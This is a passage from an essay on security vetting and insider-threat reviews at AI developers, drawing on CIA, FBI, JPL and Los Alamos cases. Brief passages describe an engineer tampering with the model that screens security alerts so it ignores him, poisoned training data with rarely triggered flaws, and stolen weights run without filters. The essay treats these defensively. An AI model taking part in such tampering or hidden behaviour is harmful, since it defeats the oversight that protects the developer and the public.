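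The fifth part is support after clearance, which Britain has long treated as part of vetting and calls "aftercare". People with clearances report changes such as a new partner or serious money trouble. Those with the highest routine clearance also have a yearly security appraisal with their line manager. If the original investigation raised a concern that was not serious enough to refuse clearance, vetting staff can stay in touch, for example to check that someone is still repaying a debt.

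A developer could adapt this quite cheaply, with emergency loans, confidential counselling and someone staff can ring after a strange approach at a conference. The counsellors should not report to the investigators, and staff need to know in advance which few things the counsellors must pass on. People will use the service only if they expect to keep their jobs afterwards. The developer could encourage them by publishing how many people reported a problem in the past year and how many of those people lost any access.

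All five parts reduce trust somewhat, and the logs probably reduce it the most. The company should tell staff which systems it monitors and who can read the results, but it can keep the exact thresholds secret.

### How many investigators the work needs

This example uses a company that enrols 3,000 staff, 340 of whom have sensitive access. The record alerts below use the federal rate, which gives 136 new actionable alerts a year. For each actionable alert, the example assumes two more that turn out to be trivial, already known or about somebody else. A private company has fewer data sources, so its real number may well be lower. The other figures are invented but plausible: each employee files two travel or contact reports a year, and each person with sensitive access sets off one log alert a month.

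| Source | Items a year | First look at each | Items needing an inquiry | Hours per inquiry | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record checks, 3,000 staff | 408 | 1 hour | 136 | 12 | 2,040 |
| Travel and contact reports, 3,000 staff | 6,000 | 10 minutes | 120 | 5 | 1,600 |
| Activity logs, 340 staff | 4,080 | 30 minutes | 204 | 10 | 4,080 |
| Total | 10,488 | | 460 | | 7,720 |

An investigator has perhaps 1,500 hours a year for casework after holidays, training and meetings, so the company needs 5.1 investigators. With five it would fall behind by 220 hours every year, and with six it could cope with a bad month. It needs them in addition to the dozen or so investigators doing first investigations.

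Log alerts take up more than half of the investigators' time, and the number of alerts depends almost entirely on how many people the company watches. If it logged all 3,000 staff in the same way, handling the alerts alone would take 24 investigators. Cutting access early also reduces this work, because people who can't reach the sensitive systems don't generate alerts on them.

An AI developer will want a model to do the first review of alerts. If a model did all of these reviews, the remaining inquiries would take 4,272 hours, the work of about three investigators. But an engineer who can change the model or its instructions could make it ignore alerts about him. People should review a random sample of the alerts that the model dismisses, and nobody should be able to edit the system that screens alerts about them.

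The company should adjust the alert thresholds every few months. If investigators close 98 per cent of one type of alert without asking anyone a question, reviewing those alerts is mostly a waste of time. But the company should not raise the thresholds just because the queue is long, since that clears the backlog without making anyone safer.

### When it can replace a first investigation

The federal system monitors people whom agencies have already investigated. Whoever receives an alert can open a file showing where the person lived, whom she knew and what she said about her debts. Most existing staff at an AI developer have no such file. If the company enrols them in December 2026, it will learn about arrests in 2027, but monitoring cannot show whether an engineer worked for the employer she listed for 2019 or who paid for her studies.

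The first run of checks returns some useful history, including old convictions, lawsuits and unpaid debts, and the company can get it for everyone within weeks. However, the checks don't cover identity, foreign ties or what a former colleague might say in an interview, which are the areas where an early recruit would have something to hide.

For staff with only ordinary access, the first run of checks plus continuing checks is probably enough, provided someone properly confirms their identity. Fully investigating the events team would take time that investigators need for the people who run the permission system. If someone on the events team later moves to a sensitive role, she should have the full investigation before she gets the new access.

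For anyone who can reach the weights, change permissions or read the vetting files, continuous evaluation can supplement a first investigation but not replace it. The company should still enrol these people on the first day, because the checks offer a little protection while they wait to be investigated. After the investigation, continuous evaluation can replace most of a reinvestigation, as it now does for federal agencies. It could also make the short rescreening intervals in the SL5 draft affordable. The company would still need to ask for updated forms and interview its custodians from time to time, since a careful agent's records will look much the same every year.

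## Reviewing what existing staff could already have taken or changed

Vetting and continuous evaluation help a company decide who should have access from now on. They do nothing about an early recruit who copied the model weights two years ago. For that, the company needs a look-back review of what people accessed, changed or approved before the new vetting began.

Staff can take a lot of data without their organisation noticing. In spring 2016 an employee copied hacking tools from a software network at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. The agency found out a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had them. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) acknowledges that the agency might still not have known about the theft if the employee had given the data to a hostile state and nobody had published it. The network did not monitor users' activity, so the task force could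 only estimate that the employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

### What the company can reset

Passwords, access keys, permissions and signing rights are the easy part of the review, because the company can replace them without knowing whether anybody misused them. Replacing them for everybody who uses a system also avoids accusing anyone. Signing rights matter because a signing key marks software as genuine, and anyone with a copy can pass off altered software as the company's own.

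Vetted people should take over the permission system before the company changes any passwords, because an agent who still administers that system could issue himself new ones. They can then close every open session, delete accounts and automatic programs that nobody can explain, and issue new credentials. Open sessions are easy to forget. According to prosecutors, Joshua Schulte, a CIA developer whom a jury convicted in 2022 of stealing the agency's files, opened an administrator session before his managers removed his privileges, and later used it to restore those privileges, copy the archive and delete log files.

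Users of the CIA network also shared administrator passwords. Sharing passwords weakens security and makes the logs less useful, because they record what an account did but not who was using it. Each administrator should get a separate account as part of the reset.

### What the company can inspect

An early recruit may also have changed code, approved other people's changes, chosen suppliers or referred friends for jobs. The company can inspect all of these, but not all equally closely. Suppose its staff have made 400,000 code changes in four years, of which 3,000 affect permissions, logging or the movement of weights. Reviewing those 3,000 at half an hour each would take one investigator 1,500 hours, or about a year. The company can use a model to read the rest, with the same safeguards as for screening alerts.

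Reviewers should look for changes that do more than described, temporary exceptions that nobody removed, and approvals given seconds after the request. Most of the problems they find will come from sloppiness. The company should fix them anyway, and can usually do so without deciding whether anyone meant harm.

Altered training data is harder to find, because the code that uses it may be sound. The company can compare the data with the originals if it kept them. Otherwise, it can test the finished model for odd behaviour, but it may miss a flaw designed to appear only in rare circumstances.

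For each supplier, the company should ask who proposed it, who owns it, and whether anyone compared it with a competitor. For each hire, the company should record who referred the person and who interviewed them. If it later confirms that someone was an agent, it should move up the vetting of the people that agent brought in. The referral itself is weak evidence against them, because an agent who wants to look like a good colleague will refer honest people too.

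### What the company cannot recall

The company can't get back copied weights, research ideas or knowledge of its defences, but it can sometimes make them less useful.

If staff may have taken the weights, the company should plan as though an outsider can run the model without its filters or monitoring, and can study it at leisure for attacks that also work on its successors. The company should therefore test newer models against attacks that its own staff develop with full access to the old one, and tell the government honestly what the old model can do. The risk falls a little with time, since weights from 2023 are worth much less today than they were then.

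Research ideas lose value too, though probably more slowly, and a rival that has used one has no reason to stop. Knowledge of the defences is easier to deal with, because the company can change what a former administrator remembers, such as the thresholds that trigger an alert, the rotas and the routes by which data may leave.

The CIA task force found that the cyber centre had built its tools without preparing "mitigation packages" in case the tools became public. A developer can write a plan for the loss of each major asset before it knows of any loss. The plan should list whom to call, what to switch off and which customers to warn.

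### The order of the review

The company should preserve its logs before it announces the vetting programme or cuts anyone's access. Many systems delete old logs automatically, and an agent who hears that vetting is coming may delete some himself. The company should copy the logs to storage that its existing administrators can't change. A lawyer can order the copying as an ordinary preservation of records, which reveals little about the reason for it. The copy should include sources that people forget, such as door records, backups, returned laptops and bills from cloud providers.

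The next step is to review access by role. For storage administrators, for example, reviewers list what someone in that job could have copied or altered in each year, then run the same searches on everyone who held it. If they start instead with a person they find odd, they will soon collect a lot of material on that person without having anything to compare it with.

Reviewers then look for staff who accessed material without a work reason. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, did this repeatedly. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes how he spent hours reading closed files on Soviet espionage while still on a criminal squad in New York. Years later he made thousands of searches on the FBI's case system for material he didn't need, and he regularly looked up his own name, his home address and the places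 where he left packages for the Russians. The system could record such searches, but the FBI examined the records only if someone had alleged wrongdoing. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, but the supervisor dismissed his concerns.

Honest people also look at things they don't need, so each pattern needs checking before anyone confronts the employee.

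| Pattern in the records | Common innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches for one's own name or for investigations | Curiosity, or a dispute with a manager | Whether the searches continued after the dispute ended |
| Months of reading another team's files | Informal help, or a transfer nobody recorded | Project records and the other team's manager |
| A large copy to an unusual place | A backup or a new laptop | Equipment records, and whether the copy still exists |
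| Use of old permissions after a change of job | Finishing earlier work | Dates, and what the person opened |
| A security hole the person found and reported | Public spirit | What they opened before reporting it |

The last row is also based on Hanssen's case. He broke into his colleagues' computers to read files on Soviet counterintelligence, grew nervous, and told his managers that he had been demonstrating a flaw. They believed him. When technicians later caught him installing a password-breaking program, he said he had been trying to connect a colour printer. Neither incident went into his personnel or security file. AI developers are right to thank staff who find security holes, but they should also record each case.

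Reviewers should widen the review only when they have evidence. Before starting, they should write down what would justify reading an individual's messages, such as a copy of protected files that the person's manager can't explain. Someone outside the review team should approve each extension and set an end date for it. Otherwise the review is likely to grow until it covers everybody, and staff will reasonably conclude that the company suspects them all.

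### When the review finds nothing

In late 1986 the FBI learned that Moscow had arrested the bureau's two most important sources in the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Six people spent months trying to find out who had betrayed them. The FBI's document controls were so poor that the team couldn't establish who had known about the two men, so they investigated no one. Their final report in September 1987 said there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. This was literally true, but Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, had given both names to the KGB two years earlier.

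An AI developer is likely to be in the same position, because start-ups seldom keep detailed logs. Suppose its logs survive for only one of the past four years, and reviewers would notice half the thefts in that year. The review would then have a one in eight chance of catching an agent who stole something once, at a random time in the four years. At the earlier rate of one agent in 5,000, there is a 45 per cent chance that a staff of 3,000 included at least one agent. A review that finds nothing lowers that chance only to about 41 per cent. With complete logs for all four years, the chance would fall to 26 per cent.

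Indirect evidence can help show what was taken. The CIA task force concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, because the folder was better protected, it held several terabytes, and WikiLeaks had published older versions from elsewhere even though newer ones would have been easier to use. A developer might learn from its cloud bills that a terabyte was sent out in one weekend. But if it normally sends out 400 terabytes a month, a thief who spread the copying over that month would add only a quarter of one per cent to the bill.

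The review's report should therefore state which systems and months the logs covered. Otherwise, a director who reads "no evidence of theft" will assume that nothing was stolen, even if the logs were incomplete.

### Who should run it

An early recruit may have hired some of the reviewers, designed the logging system or written the security rules. Even a recruit who did none of these may be able to follow the review's progress. Hanssen learned of a new search for Soviet agents in 1991 and broke off contact with the KGB around that time. In 1999 he found documents from the FBI's main espionage investigation, which colleagues had carelessly uploaded to the case system, and within a day he had the chief suspect's name.

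An outsider who has never worked for the company should therefore lead the review and report to independent directors. Outside reviewers will need someone to explain the systems, preferably a recent hire who has passed the full new vetting. The engineers who built the systems can answer questions, but they shouldn't choose the searches or see the results. The team should keep its files off the company's ordinary network. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General made similar recommendations to the FBI, including a senior post for officials from other agencies and written rules for removing possible suspects from work on a case.

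### James Angleton's hunt

Outsiders can still do great harm if they trust the wrong person, as the CIA found in the 1960s. James Angleton ran counterintelligence there from 1954 to 1974. Kim Philby, a regular lunch companion of his, turned out to be a Soviet agent, and Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, considers Angleton justified in presuming that the KGB had got into the CIA too. But his search relied on a single source, the KGB defector Anatoliy Golitsyn.

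Golitsyn arrived in December 1961 and knew of an agent, codenamed Sasha, who had worked for the CIA in Germany. He thought the man's name began with K and ended in "ski". Royden (2011), in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, describes how Golitsyn was shown a list of Slavic names and picked out Klibanski, the birth name of a CIA officer called Peter Karlow. The FBI investigated Karlow and concluded in 1963 that he wasn't Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign, reportedly at Angleton's urging. In 1964, further information from Golitsyn pointed to Igor Orlov, a former CIA contract agent who had used the name Kopatskiy.

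The hunt should have ended there, but Golitsyn asked for CIA files, and in October 1964 he named five people as Soviet agents and suggested there might be 30. Except in Orlov's case, he was now reasoning from the files about what the KGB would have done, rather than reporting things he had learned while working there. His suspects had all served in Berlin in the late 1950s, as had many loyal officers. One was the head of the CIA's Soviet division, whom Golitsyn apparently suspected partly for refusing him some files. The FBI left the joint investigation after three months.

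Richard Kovich, another of the five, had helped Soviet officials defect. According to The New York Sun's *Richard Kovich, 79, CIA Mole Suspect Who Cleared Name*, the CIA bugged his home and office and found nothing, but Angleton still blocked his promotion. Kovich learned how much the agency had held against him only after he left in 1974 and asked for his files.

Estimates of the harm vary. Royden reports that the CIA reviewed the files of "scores" of officers. According to the Deseret News's summary of his book, the journalist David Wise counted more than 120 damaged or destroyed careers and found no proof that even Orlov was a spy. Robarge thinks Wise goes too far in saying that the hunt shattered the agency, but agrees that it did more damage than Sasha had. The hunt also made the CIA distrust people offering to help, and the agency three times turned away Adolf Tolkachev, who later became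 one of its best Soviet sources.

Section 405 of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) eventually let the CIA's director give money, reinstatement or promotion to anyone whose career had suffered unfairly from allegations of disloyalty. The power lasted one fiscal year, and no court could review how the director used it. Kovich received a six-figure settlement. Karlow got close to $500,000 and a secret medal in 1989, 26 years after he lost his job.

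Royden concludes that no counterintelligence officer should have unchecked authority, and that an organisation should never show a defector any of its information beyond what he himself reported. AI developers are unlikely to employ a defector like Golitsyn, but they may well hire a confident former intelligence officer who asks for everyone's personnel files. They should give him only the records he needs to answer a specific question, and have someone else check whether his answer rests on fact or only on theory.

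### The pursuit of Brian Kelley

In the 1990s the FBI was looking for a spy who turned out to be Hanssen. It decided early that the spy worked at the CIA, and then settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had helped to uncover a suspected spy at the State Department. Someone had warned the Russians about that case. Kelley told CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* that only about seven people at the CIA had known of it, and that investigators had eliminated all the others. This reasoning would have been sound if the list had been complete, but it left out Hanssen, who worked at the FBI and also knew of the case.

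Kelley passed a polygraph test, and the investigators decided that he must be skilled enough to beat it. They sent a man to his door posing as a Russian officer and offering to help him escape. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning, and the investigators took this as further proof of his skill. They also found his hand-drawn jogging map of a nearby park and concluded that it marked places for leaving documents.

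Giving a test is pointless if investigators treat a pass as evidence of guilt. With the error rates from the earlier polygraph example, an honest person passes 84 per cent of the time and an agent 20 per cent. An investigator who thought Kelley as likely guilty as innocent should have lowered the chance of guilt to 19 per cent after he passed. Investigators can avoid this mistake by writing down, before each step, which result would count in the suspect's favour.

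In August 1999 investigators confronted Kelley and told his family and colleagues that he was a Russian agent. The CIA suspended him with pay for a year and a half. Eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed he was telling the truth, and several senior FBI managers also had doubts. The FBI left these doubts out of its 70-page report to the Justice Department and gave the department incomplete information about the weaknesses in the case. It did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000. By then it had bought a Russian file containing a recording of the spy. The voice wasn't Kelley's, and some of the team suggested that he had used an intermediary, but then someone recognised the voice as Hanssen's.

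David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that he would do nothing differently. His view is reasonable for the start of the case, since the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also found the initial choice of suspect understandable. The investigation went wrong later, when no search or test produced proof and nobody reconsidered that choice. A company should assign one person on the team to argue that the suspect is innocent, and include that argument in every report to the directors. It should also look equally hard at every group with access, including the security team.

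According to The Washington Times (2011), the FBI apologised to Kelley five months after Hanssen's arrest, and only under pressure from Congress. If a company has told an employee's colleagues about a suspicion that proves false, it should promptly tell them so in writing.

Correctly identifying one spy may not explain every loss. When American sources in Moscow began disappearing in 1985, officials first blamed Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who had fled the country. Blaming him helped hide Hanssen and the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, as The Washington Post (2002) recounted. After catching one agent, investigators should check whether his access and the dates he was active account for every known loss.

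### Acting on a credible lead

A lead is credible if the source was in a position to know it and the company can check it. An FBI tip that an engineer on the storage team met a foreign officer in Vienna in March 2024 qualifies. If the tip is only that an employee seems very interested in other people's projects, the company needs to look quietly at her work records before treating it as credible.

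Few people should know about a credible lead. In most companies the general counsel, an outside lawyer, the lead investigator, one independent director and one engineer who can retrieve logs will be enough. The suspect's manager can usually be told later. Keeping the group small makes leaks less likely and protects the suspect, since colleagues who hear of an accusation rarely forget it.

Lawyers should join the investigation on the first day, so they can say which records the company may lawfully read and make sure it collects them in a form a court will accept. The company should call the authorities, in the United States the FBI, before it questions the suspected employee. It can't lawfully tap her private phone or search her home, and a clumsy interview could warn her foreign contact. It should not run its own sting. The Justice Department's inspector general wanted prosecutors to take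 full part in a case once suspicion focused on one person, and a company can ask for the same.

The company must then decide whether to remove the suspect at once or watch for longer. Watching can produce evidence and lead to accomplices. In the OpenAI recording case, prosecutors rely partly on an alleged visit to the television five days after staff found the device. In January 2001, the FBI used a senior post in computer security to lure Hanssen back to headquarters, where it could monitor him. It arrested him five weeks later, just after he left a package for the Russians.

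Removing someone is safer for the systems but doesn't end the danger. The CIA had already fired Howard when a Soviet defector exposed him in 1985. *The CIA Agent Who Sold Out* (Pincus, 1986) reported that he persuaded the FBI he would cooperate, then slipped past the people watching him.

Whether to keep watching a suspect depends on what she can still take. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a custodian of the weights is an agent, and that an agent in her job would have a 2 per cent chance each week of copying them despite the safeguards. Watching her for eight more weeks then carries about a 3 per cent risk of losing the weights. That is probably too high, because the company can never get them back. If she can reach only research notes that she has already read, another eight weeks may do little further harm.

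The company can often reduce the risk without alerting her. It can tighten two-person control for her whole team, or close everyone's direct access to the files for "maintenance", and keep watching her. If no such measure would stop her from copying the weights, it should remove her access that day, even if the investigators would like another month. If the authorities ask it to wait, the directors should get the request in writing where possible, agree on what would end the monitoring, and review the decision every week.

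## Refusals, adverse findings and the cost to trust and retention

Some existing staff will refuse vetting, and a few of those who agree will fail it. Vetting can also drive away good people whom nobody suspects, and for an AI developer that is probably its most damaging effect. The closest precedent comes from a space laboratory in California that told thousands of staff to accept a government background check or lose their jobs.

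### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has developed and run most US unmanned space missions. NASA owns it, but the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs it and employs all its staff. The government had long done routine background checks on NASA's own civil servants, but not on JPL's staff. A 2004 presidential directive on identity badges, HSPD-12, extended the checks to JPL's staff, and in January 2007 NASA added the requirement to its contract with Caltech. JPL told staff that anyone who hadn't completed the check by October would lose access to the site and face dismissal.

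The check was light compared with a security clearance. Staff filled in a form about their addresses, education, past jobs and any illegal drug use or treatment in the previous year. The government then searched federal databases and used a two-page form to ask references and former landlords for "adverse information" about the person's finances, drinking, mental stability, general conduct or "other matters".

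Twenty-eight JPL employees sued about two months before the deadline. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* (2011), many had worked there for decades, and the government had never investigated any of them. One had designed trajectories for the Apollo Moon landings. The employees accepted most of the questions but objected to the one about drug treatment and to the open-ended ones put to their references.

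All 28 held jobs that the government classed as non-sensitive. Nextgov's *NASA employees continue HSPD-12 fight* (2008) reported that JPL's human resources director testified that more than 97 per cent of its staff were low-risk, which leaves at most about 160 of its 5,467 employees in riskier jobs. Some other agencies, including the Energy Department, did not ask comparable contractors for such checks, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), so JPL's staff could reasonably wonder what the checks were for.

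A district judge denied the employees an injunction on October 3, 2007. Two days later an appeals court granted an emergency injunction, hours before JPL was due to start advertising the jobs of people who had not complied, according to SpaceRef's *Caltech Faulted for Unfair Labor Practices at NASA’s Jet Propulsion Laboratory*, a press release from the plaintiffs. The appeals court later held that parts of the inquiry were probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in January 2011. By then the employees, who made up half of one per cent of the workforce, had held up the investigations for more than three years.

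### What the ruling gives a private employer

The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some interest in keeping personal matters private. It held that the government may still ask its workers reasonable questions without proving that each one is necessary or choosing the least intrusive wording. It accepted the question about drug treatment partly because NASA counted treatment in a person's favour. Two of the eight justices would have held that no such privacy right exists.

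The opinion quotes a claim that more than 88 per cent of US companies run background checks on their employees. ProPublica's *Supreme Court Errors Are Not Hard to Find* traced the figure to a trade association of background screeners, which could not show where it came from. The court would probably have decided the case the same way without the figure.

In *U.S. Supreme Court Holds that Constitutional Privacy Rights Do Not Restrict*, the employment lawyers Fliegel and Simmons expected the ruling to be of some help to private employers defending their background checks. But they noted that the Court had considered only constitutional privacy, so the laws on background reports and discrimination still apply in full.

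The Privacy Act of 1974, a safeguard on which the Court relied, also doesn't cover private companies. The act lets people see their federal records and ask for corrections, and an official who wilfully discloses a record illegally can face prosecution. Caltech never saw the adverse information that the government found about its staff, whereas an AI developer sees everything its own vetting finds. The developer should create a similar separation by keeping vetting files away from line managers, and it should treat a leak from those files as seriously as a leak of research.

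### Who left JPL

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who left JPL because of the checks. The plaintiffs' press release names two: Dennis Byrnes, JPL's chief engineer for flight dynamics, who retired, and Robert Nelson, the lead plaintiff, who left in 2012. A third plaintiff, the Mars rover driver Scott Maxwell, went to a large technology company, but the release gives no reason, and a fourth stayed. Two departures are 7 per cent of the plaintiffs and less than 0.04 per cent of the workforce. The true number may be higher, since others could have left without publicly giving a reason.

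Management and staff also disagreed about how much departures would matter. The human resources director was not worried, because JPL had received more than 10,000 responses to fewer than 600 job listings in 2006. Nelson thought scientists and engineers were the hardest people to recruit, because an average one would not be good enough. An AI developer faces much the same problem Nelson described, because it can have many applicants and still be unable to replace the only engineer who understands why the last training run failed.

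After the ruling, JPL made things worse by giving written reprimands to five of the plaintiffs, who had emailed colleagues about the decision and about other ways to issue badges. According to the law firm Franczek Radelet, the National Labor Relations Board found the reprimands unlawful because the employees were discussing their working conditions and JPL let staff use the same email system for social events and birth announcements. The judge who first heard the complaint also rejected JPL's argument that it had no choice about the checks, since it could have raised its employees' concerns with NASA. AI developers should expect staff to argue about vetting on the company's chat system and should allow them to do so.

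### Polygraphs at the weapons laboratories

Scientists at US nuclear weapons laboratories, unlike JPL's staff, were used to clearances and background checks, but they still revolted when the government added a test they considered unscientific.

The dispute began with intelligence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets. He spent nine months in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count and was released in September 2000. The judge said federal authorities had "embarrassed the nation", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat*.

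The Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories, had meanwhile started its first polygraph screening programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes how the number of people the programme was meant to cover kept changing.

| Date | Who set the number | People to test |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Energy Department | About 800 |
| August 1999 | Energy Department | 3,000 |
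| Autumn 1999 | Congress | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Energy Department | 800 |
| Late 2000 | Congress | About 20,000 |
| October 2006 | Energy Department | 2,000 to 2,500 |

The department had too few examiners to carry out the largest plan. Its dozen or so examiners could manage roughly 1,000 tests a year, according to *New polygraph law may mean tests for thousands of lab employees* (Widener, 2000), so testing 20,000 people once would have taken 20 years.

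*DOE lie-detector tests for employees criticized* (Saldarini, 1999) reported that more than 300 weapons designers at Los Alamos had signed a petition against the Department of Energy's polygraph tests. In *Polygraphs and Security* (1999), a panel of senior scientists at Sandia, another laboratory, reviewed the evidence and found no adequate scientific basis for assuming that the tests could identify subversives. By November 2000, just under 1,500 people had taken the test, nobody had failed and the department had caught no spies. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier polygraph example, about 240 innocent people would have failed, so the examiners must have been using a much more lenient threshold.

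Staff did not object to security in general. Patrick Weidhaas, a computer scientist with 28 years at the Livermore laboratory, told Widener that his colleagues had respected the earlier rules because they made sense. Congress seems to have cared less about retention than the department did. The 2000 law allowed some waivers, but the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that it forbade the department to base them on a need to keep a laboratory scientifically strong, so the department in effect had to ignore retention when granting them.

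The effect on retention is hard to measure. HPCwire (2000) reported that attrition among scientists in Los Alamos's computing division had more than doubled in two years. In its Advanced Computing Laboratory, 14 of the 34 full-time staff had left within the past year or were preparing to leave. But this was near the height of the dot-com boom. Los Alamos's director, John Browne, told Route Fifty (*Lab focuses on retaining staff*, 2000) that overall attrition had not changed much in five years, and that private-sector jobs and cuts to research and travel budgets mattered as much as security. *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* (Fleck, 2000) reported that Browne did tell Congress morale had suffered because staff thought the government was questioning their loyalty.

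These accounts are consistent if the security measures mostly pushed out people who already had good offers elsewhere. AI researchers are much more like the computing group than like the laboratory as a whole.

Recruitment suffered mainly among Asians and Asian Americans. A Los Alamos spokesman said that the overall quantity and quality of applicants had held up, but that the number from these groups accepting the laboratory's best posts had "virtually dried up". During an informal boycott in February 2000, no Chinese graduate student applied for its top postdoctoral fellowships, although ethnic Chinese candidates had usually made up about half of the finalists. This was probably due more to Lee's treatment than to the polygraph.

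The crackdown also made staff less willing to report problems. In 2000 Los Alamos lost two computer drives containing sensitive information and later found them. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress, reviewed the episode for the Energy Department. They concluded that people who feared prison for a security mistake would stop volunteering information about lapses, leaving investigators worse off than before.

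The Department of Energy gave up routine polygraph screening three years after the National Research Council's polygraph study. The department's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) introduced evaluations every five years for people in certain high-risk positions. These employees take a polygraph test only for a specific reason, such as signs of an unreported foreign relationship, or after random selection. Nobody loses access because of a polygraph result alone. After seven years of argument, the programme covered fewer people than the department had proposed in August 1999. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

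### Monitoring, fairness and quitting

Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that monitoring alone does modest harm. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples in a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress and almost zero with performance. Ravid and colleagues (2023) pooled 94 samples covering about 23,000 workers and also found more stress and no gain in performance, though workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was open and less invasive.

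People tend to trust an organisation more, and withdraw from it less, when they consider its way of making decisions fair. Colquitt and colleagues (2001) pooled 183 studies and found that this perceived fairness, called procedural justice, had a correlation of 0.61 with trust and −0.46 with withdrawal after correction for measurement error. Withdrawal includes absence and wanting to leave as well as leaving.

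Those figures probably overstate the effect on resignations. In most of these studies, the same people rated both fairness and their own attitudes, so a bad mood would lower both ratings. Also, people who say they want to quit often stay. Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner (2000) found a correlation of only about 0.4 between intending to quit and quitting.

A small field study by Jerald Greenberg (1990) gives better evidence about cause. A manufacturer cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of its plants. Managers at one plant explained the reasons fully and with evident regret, while managers at the other said little. Employees at the second plant stole more and were more likely to resign. The study concerned a pay cut rather than background checks, but its finding that a poor explanation increased theft as well as resignations is relevant to security teams.

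None of this research covers AI researchers or one-off background investigations. Most workers in these studies could not have got a better job offer within a week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone with such an offer may leave over something that others would only grumble about. But leading rivals are tightening security too, so an engineer who changes employers may not escape vetting for long. The studies are a decent guide to what makes vetting more or less tolerable, but they can't be used to predict how many people will leave.

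A developer could measure how vetting affects resignations by vetting staff in the same access tier in random order, then comparing resignations among those already vetted with those among people still waiting. With 300 people in the tier, the comparison would reveal only a large effect, but that is the kind management most needs to know about.

### Who bears the burden

About 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology figure cited by Just Security. In a newer count by MacroPolo's talent tracker, 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Neither figure describes one company's staff, and both groups include people who are now US citizens. If the 70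 per cent figure applied to the 340 people with sensitive access in the earlier example, 238 of them would have a foreign birthplace or degree to declare on the form.

Vetting is harder on these employees even if everyone fills in the same form. They have more relatives and addresses to list, investigators take longer to confirm records abroad, and an ordinary family visit can lead to another interview. They also have more reason to fear the result, particularly since the Commerce Department's June 2026 order showed that someone could lose access overnight because of their citizenship alone.

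Companies still have a good security reason to ask about foreign ties. A foreign government can threaten an engineer's parents or offer her brother a promotion, and its recruiters often approach people through a shared language or a former university. A company that doesn't know about a tie can't help the employee when somebody tries to exploit it.

But nationality is a poor substitute for those questions. Most of the people it flags are honest, and treating it as evidence discourages the employees whose help the company most needs. A foreign intelligence service is especially likely to approach people with ties to its country, so those employees are well placed to report an approach. They will keep quiet if they expect a report to count against them, as Baker and Hamilton warned about staff at Los Alamos.

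Driving out honest researchers can also help the rival that the company fears. Just Security notes that China actively recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming. An honest researcher who gives up on a US developer and takes a job in Beijing can lawfully take her general skill and judgement with her, so China can benefit from them without recruiting her as an agent.

The company can reduce the extra burden fairly cheaply by paying for translations and official copies of records, giving staff paid time to gather them, and setting a deadline for foreign inquiries, after which the adjudicator decides on the evidence available.

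### When someone refuses

A refusal is weak evidence that someone is a spy. Spies want to keep their access and avoid attention, so they will usually go along with vetting, as Geoffrey Prime did at GCHQ. The 28 people at JPL refused vetting openly, in court, and nobody accused any of them of spying.

A company can't let someone who refuses vetting keep access to the model weights, but a sensible rule is that she doesn't automatically lose her job. The company should explain in writing what it will ask and who will read the answers, then give her a few weeks to decide. If she objects to only one question, the company should consider whether it needs the answer. If she still refuses, it should remove her access on a date it has announced and look for other work for her.

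Caltech told JPL's staff that it would treat them as having resigned if they did not "voluntarily" consent to background checks, according to *Scientific Integrity and Executive National Security Proclamations*, an account critical of the checks. An AI developer should avoid this, because people are unlikely to believe that the consent was voluntary or that the departure was a resignation. If it intends to dismiss people who refuse, it should say so and take legal advice first.

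### Outcomes short of dismissal

Most adverse findings will give the company reason to doubt an employee but no proof that she did anything wrong. The company needs outcomes other than clearance and dismissal, because adjudicators limited to those two will tend to clear anyone they like.

| Outcome | When it fits | What the employee keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pass | A debt or foreign tie that someone might exploit | Her job and access, with extra safeguards for a fixed period | Nobody checks the conditions or ends them |
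| Move to less sensitive work | A doubt about a top-tier role that the company can't resolve | Pay, grade and the vesting of her shares | She still sees the old material through colleagues |
| Paid departure | No suitable work exists, or trust has broken down | Severance and some extra vesting | The company stops an inquiry that it should finish |
| Dismissal | Proven, serious dishonesty | Whatever the law and her contract require | The company mistakes a suspicion for proof |

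A conditional pass might require an engineer to work under two-person control for six months while she pays off a debt. The company should write down what would end the conditions. Otherwise, she will remain under them indefinitely and start considering other jobs.

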